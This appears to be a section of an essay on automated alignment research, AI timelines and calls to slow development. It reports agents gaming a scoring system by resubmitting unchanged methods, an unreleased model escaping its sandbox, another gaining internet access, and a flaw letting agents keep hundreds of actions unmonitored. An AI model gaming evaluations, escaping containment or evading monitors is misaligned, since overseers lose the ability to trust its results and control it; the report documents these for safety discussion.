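### What Anthropic's automated researchers achieved

The best evidence for automated alignment research comes from an experiment at Anthropic. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported that AI agents could find training methods that reduce ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking.

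Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed methods and used each method to train a small model for about half an hour. Each method's score was the geometric mean of its improvements on three to five safety benchmarks, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve on even one benchmark. The agents never saw the test questions, and they couldn't copy answers from a stronger model.

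For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with AI safety experience for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favors the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and each winning method was the best of about 150 noisy results.

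In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released.

This is impressive engineering, and it supports the view that developers can fix many problems without a theory. But the agents learned whether a method worked by training a model and testing it, which isn't yet the science that Resolution wants. They also needed a benchmark for each problem, and nobody has one for a goal that a model hides successfully. Chen and colleagues found that optimizing against a single benchmark didn't produce results that generalized, which is a useful observation but not an explanation.

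A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance. None of these attempts became a reported method, but the researchers note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Chen and colleagues expect progress to slow when failures appear only during days of independent work, since each test will then take much longer. They suggest training a forecaster on past generations of models to predict new failures in the next one, and another to predict which fixes will work. Their own records would be a good place to start, because the agents had to describe each method in full before seeing its result. Researchers could use those descriptions to test whether a theory predicts which of the 1,601 methods succeeded.

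### Years needed and years available

Paul Christiano, who co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, now leads the Alignment Research Center, which is working on a theoretical backup plan in case current methods fail. In lectures from late 2026, he sees a high risk that AI systems will take control from humans within three years, though he says any number for this risk is a subjective opinion (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). The table compares his forecast of faster progress and Irving's dates for superintelligence with the researchers' own schedules.

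| Development | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Much faster gains in AI capabilities (Christiano) | 2027 to 2028 |
| Resolution has 40 to 80 full-time staff (its plan) | Mid-2028 |
| Superintelligence, if progress is fast (Irving) | Mid-2028 to mid-2029 |
| Solutions to ten open problems in deep learning theory (Simon and colleagues) | By about 2036 |
| Superintelligence, if progress is slow (Irving) | 2036 to 2046 |

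If Irving's later dates are right, theorists have a reasonable chance of finishing much of the work. If his earlier dates are right, Resolution would reach its planned size at about the time superintelligence arrives.

Automation would then have to make up the difference. Suppose the science needs ten more years at the current pace and only two and a half are available. Research would have to go four times as fast, starting now. If a quarter of the work is judgment that AI can't speed up, that quarter alone would take the full two and a half years, leaving no time for the rest. So how much of the work still needs experienced people matters more than how quickly models can prove theorems.

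Developers could also slow down. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model gained limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on October 1.

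OpenAI spent eleven days, about 0.3 percent of a decade, having agents attack its defenses and repairing the flaws they found. That is a much more limited job than explaining how training shapes goals, and even it may be unfinished. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported on October 22 that they had found further weaknesses during a pilot review. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

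Support for a longer slowdown is growing. Common Dreams' *The Gordian Knot of AI Alignment* reports that Amodei called for a global slowdown in September, and Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now. thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* cites a poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans favored slowing or stopping AI development, and describes members of Congress crowding into a meeting with Soares to ask how much time is left.

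Irving distinguishes a pause of a few months, just before developers train a dangerous model, from a treaty that slows development in several countries for longer. During a short pause, developers could switch to safer training methods that are two to ten times slower, if such methods already exist. Only a treaty would give theorists close to the time they expect to need. Irving thinks agreement among fewer than ten company heads and political leaders could slow development substantially, but he says the company heads don't want to slow down unilaterally.

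Theory might help bring about a slowdown before it can make training safe. Irving says that showing that an alignment method faces a fundamental obstacle could justify slowing down or ruling out a training procedure. Such a result could come much sooner than a general theory, because one clear failure in a simple model may be enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to use the method at full scale.
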